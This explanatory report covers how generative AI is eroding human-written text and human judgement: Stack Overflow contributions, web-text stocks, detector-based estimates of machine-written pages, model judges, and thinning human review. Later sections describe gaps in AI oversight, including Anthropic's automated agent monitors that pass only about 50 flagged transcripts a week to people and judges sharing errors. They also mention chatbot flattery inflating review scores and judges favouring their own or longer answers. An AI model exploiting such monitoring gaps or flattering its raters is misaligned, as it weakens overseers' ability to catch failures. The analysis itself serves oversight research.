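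Shan and Qiu (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Generative AI on Users’ Voluntary Knowledge Contribution*, studied people who used ChatGPT to answer questions on Stack Overflow. According to ExpertFile's *Using AI tools empowers and burdens users in online Q&A communities*, these people contributed almost 17% more answers a day than people who did not, and their answers were about 23% shorter. The answers were also easier to read. Shan and Qiu conclude that contributors learn from AI, but that intensive use weakens the gain because contributors have to spend effort understanding the model's output. The University of Florida reports that Shan and Qiu favour moderated use over a complete ban.

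The number of answers rose by 17%, but each was 23% shorter, so the total amount of human-written text fell by roughly 10%, even if people wrote every word themselves. The shorter answers also suggest a simpler reason why answers grew longer after Stack Overflow's ban. If AI help makes answers shorter, some contributors would write longer ones once they stopped using it, whether or not they felt a need to prove their expertise.

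### What a site's owners could change

Site owners have the most direct control over feedback and visibility, the two factors with the best experimental support. For example, they could show a newcomer's unanswered question to people who know the subject without waiting for someone to upvote it. This should work best while enough people remain to answer. According to SmarterArticles, Du and colleagues found that the median wait for a first answer had grown by two to five hours across the three groups of sites.

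Recognition is harder to restore, but a site could base it on things that are difficult to fake. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 82.4% of respondents gave a lot of weight to how professionally a contributor responded to initial feedback, and 81.2% to evidence of testing. Only 23.4% gave as much weight to an active GitHub profile. Stack Overflow could, for instance, display answers more prominently when their authors show that they ran the code. None of the studies of bans tested whether that would keep experts on the site.

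Contributors' trust depends heavily on the decisions of a platform's owners. Wu and colleagues recommend binding commitments to community input, so that a company can't consult its volunteers and then ignore them. They base this recommendation on interviews and messages. An owner also can't satisfy every contributor. For example, a public data dump gives the Stack Exchange strikers what they wanted, but it also lets AI developers collect the work of people who would rather they didn't.

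Site owners can do least about the loss of easy questions, because a chatbot replies in seconds and a stranger may take hours. But they could help the beginners who still join. Zhou and colleagues propose AI tools that teach new Wikipedia editors the site's rules and guide them through the work, so that they learn to check a source before they have to defend an entire article.

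## How much human text exists, and how much new text is still human

People have written so much online that even a site as famous as Stack Overflow is a tiny part of the total. If all its volunteers left, the amount of text available for pretraining would hardly change. Machine-written text has a larger effect on the share of new text that is human. Studies using different methods estimate that language models now write or edit between a third and a half of new English web pages.

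### Estimating the stock

The best-known estimate of the stock of human text comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its paper *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) measures text in tokens, the fragments that a model reads and predicts. An English token averages about 0.8 of a word, so a 400-word answer is about 500 tokens.

The team used Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages, as a stand-in for the public web. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

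$$250 \text{ billion pages} \times 7{,}000 \text{ bytes} \div 4 \text{ bytes per token} \approx 440 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

The central estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 130 to 2,100 trillion after allowing for uncertainty in each number. The range is wide mainly because Google's index could hold from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages.

Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that developers could use only 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making models much worse. They then raised the total because a model can learn more from training on the same text several times, which they treated as equivalent to having up to five times as much text. Epoch AI puts the resulting "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

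The effective stock therefore counts the same text more than once. The amount of distinct, usable text is smaller, roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens if it makes up 10% to 40% of the 510 trillion.

### When developers might use all of it

Villalobos and colleagues forecast demand in two ways and gave each equal weight. One was to extend the past trend, in which training datasets grew about 2.4-fold a year and the largest had reached around 10 trillion tokens. The other started from computing power. Training takes about six operations per token for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and earlier research had found that a given amount of computing goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter. If $C$ is the number of operations and $D$ the number of tokens, the model has $D/20$ parameters, so

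$$C = 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}$$

By this formula, a training run of $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations would need about 400 trillion tokens. The team expected developers to reach that scale in 2028, its median estimate for when a single run would use the whole effective stock, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

The date depends heavily on how developers train their models. Many train a smaller model on more text than the formula recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Epoch AI calculated that modest "overtraining" would bring the date forward to 2027, and extreme overtraining to 2025.

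In 2022, Epoch AI forecast that developers would use all high-quality text by 2024. It moved the date after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than collections of books and papers, and that repeating text during training does little harm. The date changed because developers had learned to use more of the existing text, not because people had suddenly written more. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* still contains the 2024 reasoning. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, more than 10 trillion tokens, is too loose a lower bound to test the forecast.

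Substitution makes almost no difference to this forecast, because developers' demand for text is growing much faster than the stock. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the stock grows by between 0% and 10% a year. If the true rate was 5% and AI use stopped all growth in 2024, the stock in 2028 would be 18% smaller than expected. But with demand growing 2.4-fold a year, developers would reach the limit less than three months sooner.

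Progress could continue even after developers have used the whole stock. Villalobos and colleagues expect them to find other sources, including synthetic data, though how well synthetic data replaces human text is a separate question.

### Stack Overflow in tokens

Stack Overflow has about 60.4 million questions and answers. Assuming an average of 200 tokens each, they total about 12 billion tokens, or 0.004% of Epoch AI's effective stock. Even at 1,000 tokens each, the share would be only 0.02%.

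The annual loss is smaller still. Before ChatGPT, people wrote about 60,000 posts a week on Stack Overflow, or roughly 620 million tokens a year at the same length. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, including private messages. If all posting on Stack Overflow stopped, that total would fall by less than one part in 250,000.

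Developers have nevertheless made a point of including the site. Han and colleagues note that Stack Exchange material was a core component of the training data for LLaMA, Meta's early language model. If only one page on the web explains why a database driver fails after an update, a trillion extra tokens of recipes and hotel reviews won't teach a model the fix. The page may also be fairly reliable, because other programmers tried the answer and voted or commented on it.

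Some of this information can't come from an archive. Han and colleagues found that the share of Python questions tagged for OpenAI's programming interface rose almost 19-fold after ChatGPT's release, from 0.008% to 0.150%. Many related tags, such as the one for large language models, did not exist before. Sites like Stack Overflow are valuable for training because they hold new, checked and specialised information, so the number of missing tokens is a poor measure of what a model would lose.

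### How detectors work and what their errors do

Most estimates of AI writing come from detectors, programs that score how closely a text resembles a model's output. Some, such as those from the company Pangram, learn from examples that people have labelled as human-written, AI-edited or AI-generated. Binoculars, an open-source detector, works without labelled examples. It uses two language models to compare how surprising a text's words are with how surprising a model's own word choices would be, and flags the text if it is unusually predictable by that standard.

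Every detector misses some AI text and wrongly flags some human text. Let $\theta$ be the true share of AI text, $q$ the share that the detector flags, $s$ the fraction of AI texts it catches, and $f$ the fraction of human texts it flags by mistake. Then

$$q = s\theta + f(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

The same percentage of flagged pages can imply very different amounts of AI text, depending on the detector's error rates. Suppose a detector flags 20% of pages. If it catches 72% of AI texts and wrongly flags 4.5% of human ones, AI wrote about 23% of the pages. If it catches only 36% of AI texts and wrongly flags the same 4.5% of human ones, the AI share is about 49%. If it catches 72% but wrongly flags 15%, the AI share is about 9%.

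These error rates vary with the text's length and formatting. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. Binoculars was close to useless on texts of up to ten words, where it wrongly flagged 35% of human writing. It also missed more AI-generated text when a web page's formatting code surrounded it. Pangram's commercial detector made no errors on texts longer than 50 words in these tests.

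However, a detector test may be too easy if researchers generated the texts themselves. On one broad benchmark, the free version of Pangram's detector identified 72% of the AI texts in English and 36% of those in other languages.

### How much of the web is machine-written

The newest estimate tries to correct for all of this. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran the free Pangram detector on 5.1 million Common Crawl pages from January 2019 to August 2026. They also ran Binoculars on the pages that contained English. They assumed that almost nobody published AI text before 2022, so they treated flags on earlier pages as mistakes and used them to measure how often each kind of page is falsely flagged.

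An estimated 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 33% among English-only pages and 17% among pages with no English.

A month earlier, the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI writing in 10% of English pages. This figure is much lower, although the study used the same archive and detector.

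Two choices probably explain most of the gap. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, and only 58% of the pages in Common Crawl passed this and their other checks. Pew Research Center used a stricter detector setting. It reports that this setting flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay and colleagues' setting flagged 4.5% of early English-language pages. A stricter setting flags less human text by mistake but misses more AI text, and Pew didn't correct for the misses. By a rough calculation, the two results would agree if almost all AI text was on the longer pages and the stricter setting caught about half of it.

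The higher figure is more useful because it allows for detector errors, but its range of 22.9% to 24.4% understates the uncertainty. Binoculars did little better than chance on real web pages, according to the team's own model, so the result depends mostly on one other detector. That detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of early pages that mixed English with another language. Such pages make up a quarter of the sample, and the team's estimate for them, 20%, is smaller than the error it had to remove. If human writing or website templates changed after 2022 in ways that trigger the detector, the correction could be wrong in either direction. The team allowed for one such change but had to assume its likely size.

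Most of the pages in these samples are old or undated, so the samples don't show how much of the newest writing comes from machines. Dolezal and colleagues looked only at pages new to the Internet Archive and estimated that about 35% of newly published English websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The Pew team also got 35% for pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those may not be typical.

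*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the search-marketing firm Graphite, gives a higher figure. Graphite found that 36% of new articles were mainly AI-written within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, after which the share levelled off at about half. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite sampled 55,400 English pages it had classified as articles or lists. The sample leaves out product pages, event notices and much else, so the result doesn't apply to the whole web.

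| Study | Pages counted | Latest date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Crawlable pages with enough text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
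| Graphite | New English articles | March 2026 | 50% |

Graphite's plateau and the accelerating growth in Common Crawl are compatible. If the machine-written share of new articles stays at half, the share among all pages still rises as new pages join or replace old ones.

These percentages don't show that people write less. If people publish 100 pages a day and companies add 50 machine-written ones, the AI share is 33% but the supply of human text is unchanged. The supply falls only when a machine-written page replaces one that a person would have written. This may happen when a small business uses AI for website text it used to pay someone to write, but not when a spammer generates a site that would not otherwise exist. The studies can't distinguish between these two cases.

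AI text is also spread unevenly across sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. The AI share was 12% in the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% in the bottom group, which includes small businesses and personal sites. The two least-linked groups account for almost four-fifths of the growth since 2021. The share was about 6% on American university and government sites and 29.5% on .com sites. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which detected AI use in roughly 9%, mostly in small local papers.

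A developer who favours well-linked and institutional sites therefore gets less machine-written text than you would expect from the headline figure. But a filter like this also removes text that exists nowhere else, such as village council minutes and hobbyists' repair notes.

Dolezal and colleagues found that pages the detector flagged as AI text were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other pages, and far more positive in tone. This might be partly because people use AI more for marketing, which is positive and repetitive even when humans write it. The team also had people check factual claims from the pages and found no evidence that errors became more common in months with more AI text. AI-written pages may therefore add less variety to a training set without adding more falsehoods, though a comparison of about 33 months could easily miss a modest change in accuracy.

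### Wikipedia, research papers and code

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, calibrated two AI-text detectors to wrongly flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. The detectors then flagged more than 5% of newly created English articles, and fewer in German, French and Italian. False positives would account for about one percentage point, so at least about 4% of the new English articles probably contained AI text. The true share could be higher because the detectors also miss some AI text. The flagged articles were often low in quality or self-promotional, so editors may since have deleted many of them.

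This figure is two years old and covers only new articles, while most Wikipedia edits change existing ones. Those changes are harder to classify. *WETBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests detectors on specific editing tasks in three languages, reports that all types of detector struggled. A count of flagged articles could therefore miss most cases where an editor has a model reword a paragraph.

Older Wikipedia articles weren't necessarily written by people either. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that automatic tools generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and that a single user generated over a million in Egyptian Arabic. Wikipedia's first bot turned American census results into articles about towns. Programs like these fill in templates from a database, so they can't invent plausible facts as a language model can, but their output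 isn't human-written.

*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) points to word frequencies as an alternative to detectors. Researchers measure how often people used certain words before ChatGPT and how often models use them, then calculate what mixture of the two best matches recent text. This estimates AI's share of a whole collection without classifying any single document. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, used the method on more than a million papers and estimated that models had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science abstracts by September 2024. The method would overstate AI use if scientists had themselves started using the words that models use often. It also can't distinguish correcting a researcher's English from writing the abstract, which matters if the aim is to preserve human findings.

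In *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions on GitHub. They estimate that AI wrote about 30% of the functions that programmers in the United States uploaded at the end of 2024, and about 12% of those from China. The share is probably much higher now, because tools that write and submit whole changes have spread since then. Unlike most prose, code can be tested by running it, so a machine-written function that passes good tests may be as useful for training as a human-written one.

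### Text that crawlers may not collect

Developers can also lose access to text that people still write. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 websites whose text appears in widely used training collections. In a single year, site owners put more than 5% of the text in one large collection, C4, completely off limits to AI crawlers. For the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, the figure was more than 28%. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

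Site owners have more reason to block AI crawlers when their text is valuable, so the losses are concentrated in the text most useful for training. News sites and active forums may block crawlers that spam sites have no reason to refuse. In July 2025 the internet company Cloudflare made blocking easier by making it the default for new customers' sites.

Blocking also affects the measured share of AI text. Suppose a crawler can reach 100 pages, 20 of them machine-written. If the owners of 20 human-written pages then block it, the AI share of the remaining pages rises from 20% to 25% without any new writing. Common Crawl doesn't cover sites that block it or require a login, so the 24% estimate describes only the text an ordinary crawler can collect.

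A developer that copied a site before its owner blocked crawlers still has the copy, so new developers are at a disadvantage to established ones even if everyone respects those blocks from now on.

Licences restore access for those who can pay. A 2024 partnership gave OpenAI direct access to Stack Overflow's content. The Wikimedia Foundation sells Wikimedia Enterprise, which delivers Wikipedia's articles quickly and in bulk to large users, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Anyone may still copy the articles for free, so these buyers are paying for convenience and reliability.

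Neither arrangement directly produces new writing. The money goes to the organisation that runs the site, and it helps sustain the supply of new text only if the organisation spends it on keeping contributors. A licence bought in 2026 for Stack Overflow's archive covers a lot of text about older software but very few new questions.

### Chat logs and coding sessions as a replacement

People still describe their problems in writing, but increasingly to a chatbot. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models generated 100 billion words a day in 2024. That is about 125 billion tokens, or ten times the Stack Overflow archive. The models wrote most of this text, so most of it isn't human data. But even if people typed one word for every ten they received, they would have written as much in a day as Stack Overflow's users did in over a decade.

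Volume is again the wrong measure, because a coding session can record failed attempts that a forum question, usually a tidy summary written afterwards, leaves out. If a programmer asks an AI tool to update a shop's payment system, the log may include the original code, the tool's changes, the error messages, the test results and the edits she reversed by hand. Few people would post all that in public, and many employers would forbid it. Such a log is probably better than a question with a short answer for teaching a model to carry out long tasks.

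The log has no comments from a second person who knows the subject. Suppose the tool's code change passes the tests but charges some customers twice when their connection drops. On a public site, someone might point out the fault in the accepted answer a year later, and others could vote the warning up. The programmer's session ended when the tests passed, so the log counts as a success. If she later finds the fault and fixes it with another tool, the company behind the first tool may never learn of it.

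A company can partly make up for this by searching its logs for questions on which the model keeps failing, then paying specialists to answer them or build automatic tests. Chat logs are a very good guide to what people need to know, even where they don't contain the answer. But the company then has to pay for work that volunteers used to do for free, and it can miss the model's failures because users who trust a wrong answer don't complain about it.

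Other private text is even harder to use. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, more than three times the effective public stock. They calculate that adding all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and they doubt that anyone will do so. The text belongs to rival companies, much of it is low quality, and training on people's private messages would gravely violate their privacy.

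The same concern applies to chatbot conversations, in which people discuss illnesses, employers and unreleased products. Even a company that wanted to share its logs with researchers or rivals couldn't simply publish them the way Stack Overflow published its archive.

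## Human judgement in rating, testing and supervising AI

When a paid rater picks the warmer of two letters written by a chatbot, the resulting data may be a single click. A model could produce the same click for a fraction of a cent, so the main reason to pay a rater is to get a person's judgement. AI can reduce the supply of these judgements if raters secretly ask a model, if developers openly give the job to a model, or if people rely on AI help for so long that they get worse at judging without it.

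### Raters, respondents and reviewers who ask a model

People who earn a fixed sum per task can earn more by letting a chatbot do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) tested how common this was on Mechanical Turk by rerunning a task in which workers summarise research abstracts. They recorded keystrokes and trained a classifier to recognise machine-written summaries, then combined the two to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

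That study covered one task, soon after ChatGPT's release, and Veselovsky and colleagues warn that other tasks may suit a model less well. Choosing between two short replies takes a few seconds, about as long as pasting them into a chatbot, so a worker would save little time by cheating. The temptation is greater when the worker has to compare two long legal memos. Cheating on a rating is also harder to detect than pasting in a summary, because a click leaves almost no text or keystrokes to examine.

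Survey researchers recruit people through some of the same marketplaces and have the same worry. Sean Westwood, a government professor at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that answers online surveys on its own. Kiwiblog's *AI and online panels* (2025) quotes his finding that the agent had a 99.8% success rate on tests made up of instructions to follow, logic puzzles and questions designed to expose a machine. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person.

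Westwood showed what an agent can do but did not measure how many respondents use one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that he overstates the case and conflates risks that researchers should treat separately. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found little sign of chatbots in survey data so far. Rothschild's group and the team that ran this study both include employees or past advisers of Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply by Rothschild and colleagues. But Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who studies bad survey data and was not involved in the chatbot study, called it rigorous.

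Some responses that look machine-generated come from people. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher named Litman traced suspicious survey answers to people in other countries who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money. Some of them bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker accounts on Facebook. Their answers were useless even though people wrote them, so a developer who confirmed that every rater was human would still have to check whether the raters had read the question.

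Peer review provides evidence of actual AI use. Late in 2025, researchers who had submitted papers to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, received oddly long reviews that asked for unusual statistical analyses. After one of them offered a reward for scanning the conference's submissions for AI text, the detection company Pangram screened 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*. Pangram classified 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

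Pangram sells the detector, so it benefits from alarming results. But it ran the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and reports that the detector labelled none of them fully AI-generated. Detector errors are therefore unlikely to explain a figure as high as 21%. Each paper had about four reviews, so if the AI-generated ones were distributed at random, roughly 60% of papers received at least one.

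A detector examines only wording, though. If a reviewer reads a paper, decides that it is weak and has a model write up the reasons, the verdict is still human. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. Judging by the scores, at least some reviewers seem to have delegated more than the wording. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that fully AI-generated reviews gave papers 4.4 points on average, compared with 4.1 from fully human ones. Pangram attributes this difference to chatbots' tendency to flatter people. Another possible explanation is that careless reviewers are both more lenient and more likely to use a chatbot.

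### How a model's ratings replace a person's

Developers can also use a model as the judge deliberately. A typical procedure for producing preference data without human raters looks like this:

1. The developer collects requests, such as "write a letter declining a job offer".
2. The model in training writes two answers to each request.
3. A second model, the judge, receives the request, both answers and written criteria, and picks the better answer. The developer often swaps the order of the answers and asks again, because some judges favour whichever comes first.
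4. The developer trains a third model, called a reward model, to predict the judge's choices by giving each answer a score.
5. The model in training practises on new requests, and the developer adjusts it towards answers with high scores.

The usual formula in step 4 turns the difference between two scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$, into the probability that the judge prefers answer A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

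If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73%.

Collecting human preference data can follow the same steps, except that a paid rater does step 3, so a developer can switch from people to a model by changing only that step. People still write the criteria, and they may check a sample of the choices. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a chatbot to be harmless using a model's ratings, guided by a few pages of written principles, in place of many thousands of human judgements about harm. They kept human ratings for helpfulness.

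Good judge models agree with people fairly well on ordinary requests. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other. By that measure, replacing one human rater with GPT-4 would barely reduce agreement.

However, an agreement rate doesn't show whether the disagreements follow a pattern. Suppose an AI judge differs from people on 200 of 1,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on many comparisons will mostly average out those errors if they are random. But if the judge got them wrong because it favours long answers, the reward model will learn to score long answers higher too, and training will then push the chatbot to pad its replies. Zheng and colleagues found a preference for longer answers, along with signs that some judges favour their own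 answers.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If five judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 6% of cases. If all five are wrong on the same cases, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Different language models seem to make the same mistakes more often than one would like. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models used as judges give higher scores to models that resemble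 them.

People share errors too. Raters from one country may all miss the same insult, and tired raters may all prefer the confident answer. But their mistakes don't come from the model's training data, so they may catch errors that a similar model would miss. This is the best argument for keeping some human judgements after a model has reached the same average accuracy. It doesn't establish how many are needed, and a developer might need far fewer than before.

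### Claude as a judge of Claude's work

Anthropic used its own models as judges when it measured how much of its AI research those models now do. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an index based on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

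IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, including Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. One Claude model investigated how people and AI had done the work in each category, and a separate Claude graded the category on the scale. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the research and development work in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the share for February as less than 1%.

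Using a separate model to grade prevents the investigator from approving its own account, but it doesn't help with errors the two models share. For example, Claude might take a tidy log of an agent's work as evidence that the agent led it, and overlook a conversation at someone's desk that settled the approach. Both copies would probably make that mistake. Such errors are less likely to explain the rise since February, provided the same method produced both figures. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. Engineers could check Claude's grades by grading a few hundred of the same tasks without seeing them.

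METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since examined a closely related question. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR had a high level of access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. People at METR could judge it for themselves, but readers can't check most of the evidence behind their judgements.

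Models also do most of the checking of Anthropic's AI agents. About 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's main internal platform in August, and Mint reports that an automated monitor screens every action before it happens. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

So people see about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. Since the system flags only one or two transcripts in every thousand, they see roughly one in every one or two million overall by this route. No company could have staff read tens of millions of transcripts a week, and many are presumably routine. How the 50 are chosen is more worrying than how few there are. If people only see the cases that automated systems rank as most serious, they won't find the kinds of failure those systems miss. Reading even 50 more transcripts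 a week, chosen at random, would give them some chance of noticing such a failure if it were common.

### Twice as many code changes for each reviewer

Human review can also shrink because there is too much to read, without anyone deciding that a model judges better. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this at a mid-sized software company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

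The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. AI's share of the increase is less certain. The team's main estimate, based on comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. Someone has to review the extra changes whatever caused them.

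The total number of code changes grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more people writing code, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that drew a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half.

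These are shares of a growing total, so they don't by themselves show whether the counts rose or fell. The table converts them to approximate counts, with the starting total set to 100 changes.

| Code changes | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

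The company's staff wrote about two-thirds more code review comments than before, which increased the supply of human judgement that could be used to train a model. But nine times as many changes went through without any human review, so human oversight got weaker. A count of reviews would therefore be misleading as a measure of oversight.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that the AI reviews were effective, or that many of the earlier human reviews had achieved little. It is weak evidence about problems that are rarer or slower to appear. A fault that gives one customer access to another's records may go unnoticed for years, and nobody would reverse the change in the meantime.

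Reviewers also still paid attention to AI-written code. When the team compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to completion. But reviewers had more changes to review. Typical reviewers still commented on about three changes a month, as they had before, and approved most of the extra ones without comment.

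This was one company, with unlimited spending on AI tools and a public target to meet, and others may manage better. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period studied, 17% of proposed changes showed traces of AI use. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without such traces, the same rate as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted each contributor equally instead of each change, so a small number of very productive people probably account for it.

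The paper found a much larger drop among contributors it calls "fleet operators", apparently people who direct many AI agents at once. About half of their changes received human review in early 2024, and the rate later fell below 30%. If more programmers come to work this way, the steady 80% may not last. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human review had become the constraint on Anthropic's software work.

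### Skill after AI assistance

Having enough reviewers is little use if they can no longer spot faults. The most direct evidence on this comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI tools now draw a box on the screen around anything suspicious. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the box might search less carefully without it.

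Budzyń and colleagues (2025) tested this at four centres in Poland, where 19 experienced doctors had recently started using such a tool. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

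That would be a serious loss for patients if AI caused it. But the study did not randomly assign doctors or patients to AI, and it had no comparison group that went without the tool. The patients may have differed between the two periods, the season changed, and detection may already have been falling. The team adjusted for some of these differences and still found an effect, but three months on either side of a single event in one country is weak evidence for a general claim that AI use reduces skill.

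A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again, across 5,013 colonoscopies. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require laboratory results.

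| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more with AI. After AI was taken away, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, once the team adjusted for differences between patients.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when their unaided work was measured, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might fade once people stop using the tool. That would be good for the doctors but less so for oversight, since few employers plan to withdraw AI.

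The Norwegian result also does not rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI hadn't improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it, and people are unlikely to lose a skill they keep using. The less experienced doctors were about a year and a half further into the trial by the last phase, and ordinary practice could have hidden some loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer procedures in that phase, too few to show a modest change. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that unaided detection did not fall after AI arrived, but it ran for three years, so practice could have hidden a loss there too.

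It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to people who supervise AI systems. Programmers who let a model write most of their code may lose the habit of tracing faults by hand, which they need when they review the model's work. Or they may get better at reviewing because they do so much of it. A company could use the Norwegian design to test this by having reviewers check code with planted faults, with and without AI help, every few months.

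### What developers still pay people to do

AI developers still spend heavily on human judges, which suggests that models can't yet replace them. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI, which supplies AI companies with ratings and expert-written examples, took in more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million at its rival Scale AI. That October, TechCrunch reported that Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals for such work, was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year. These figures are a year old or more, so spending may have fallen since, but they date from well after judge models became common.

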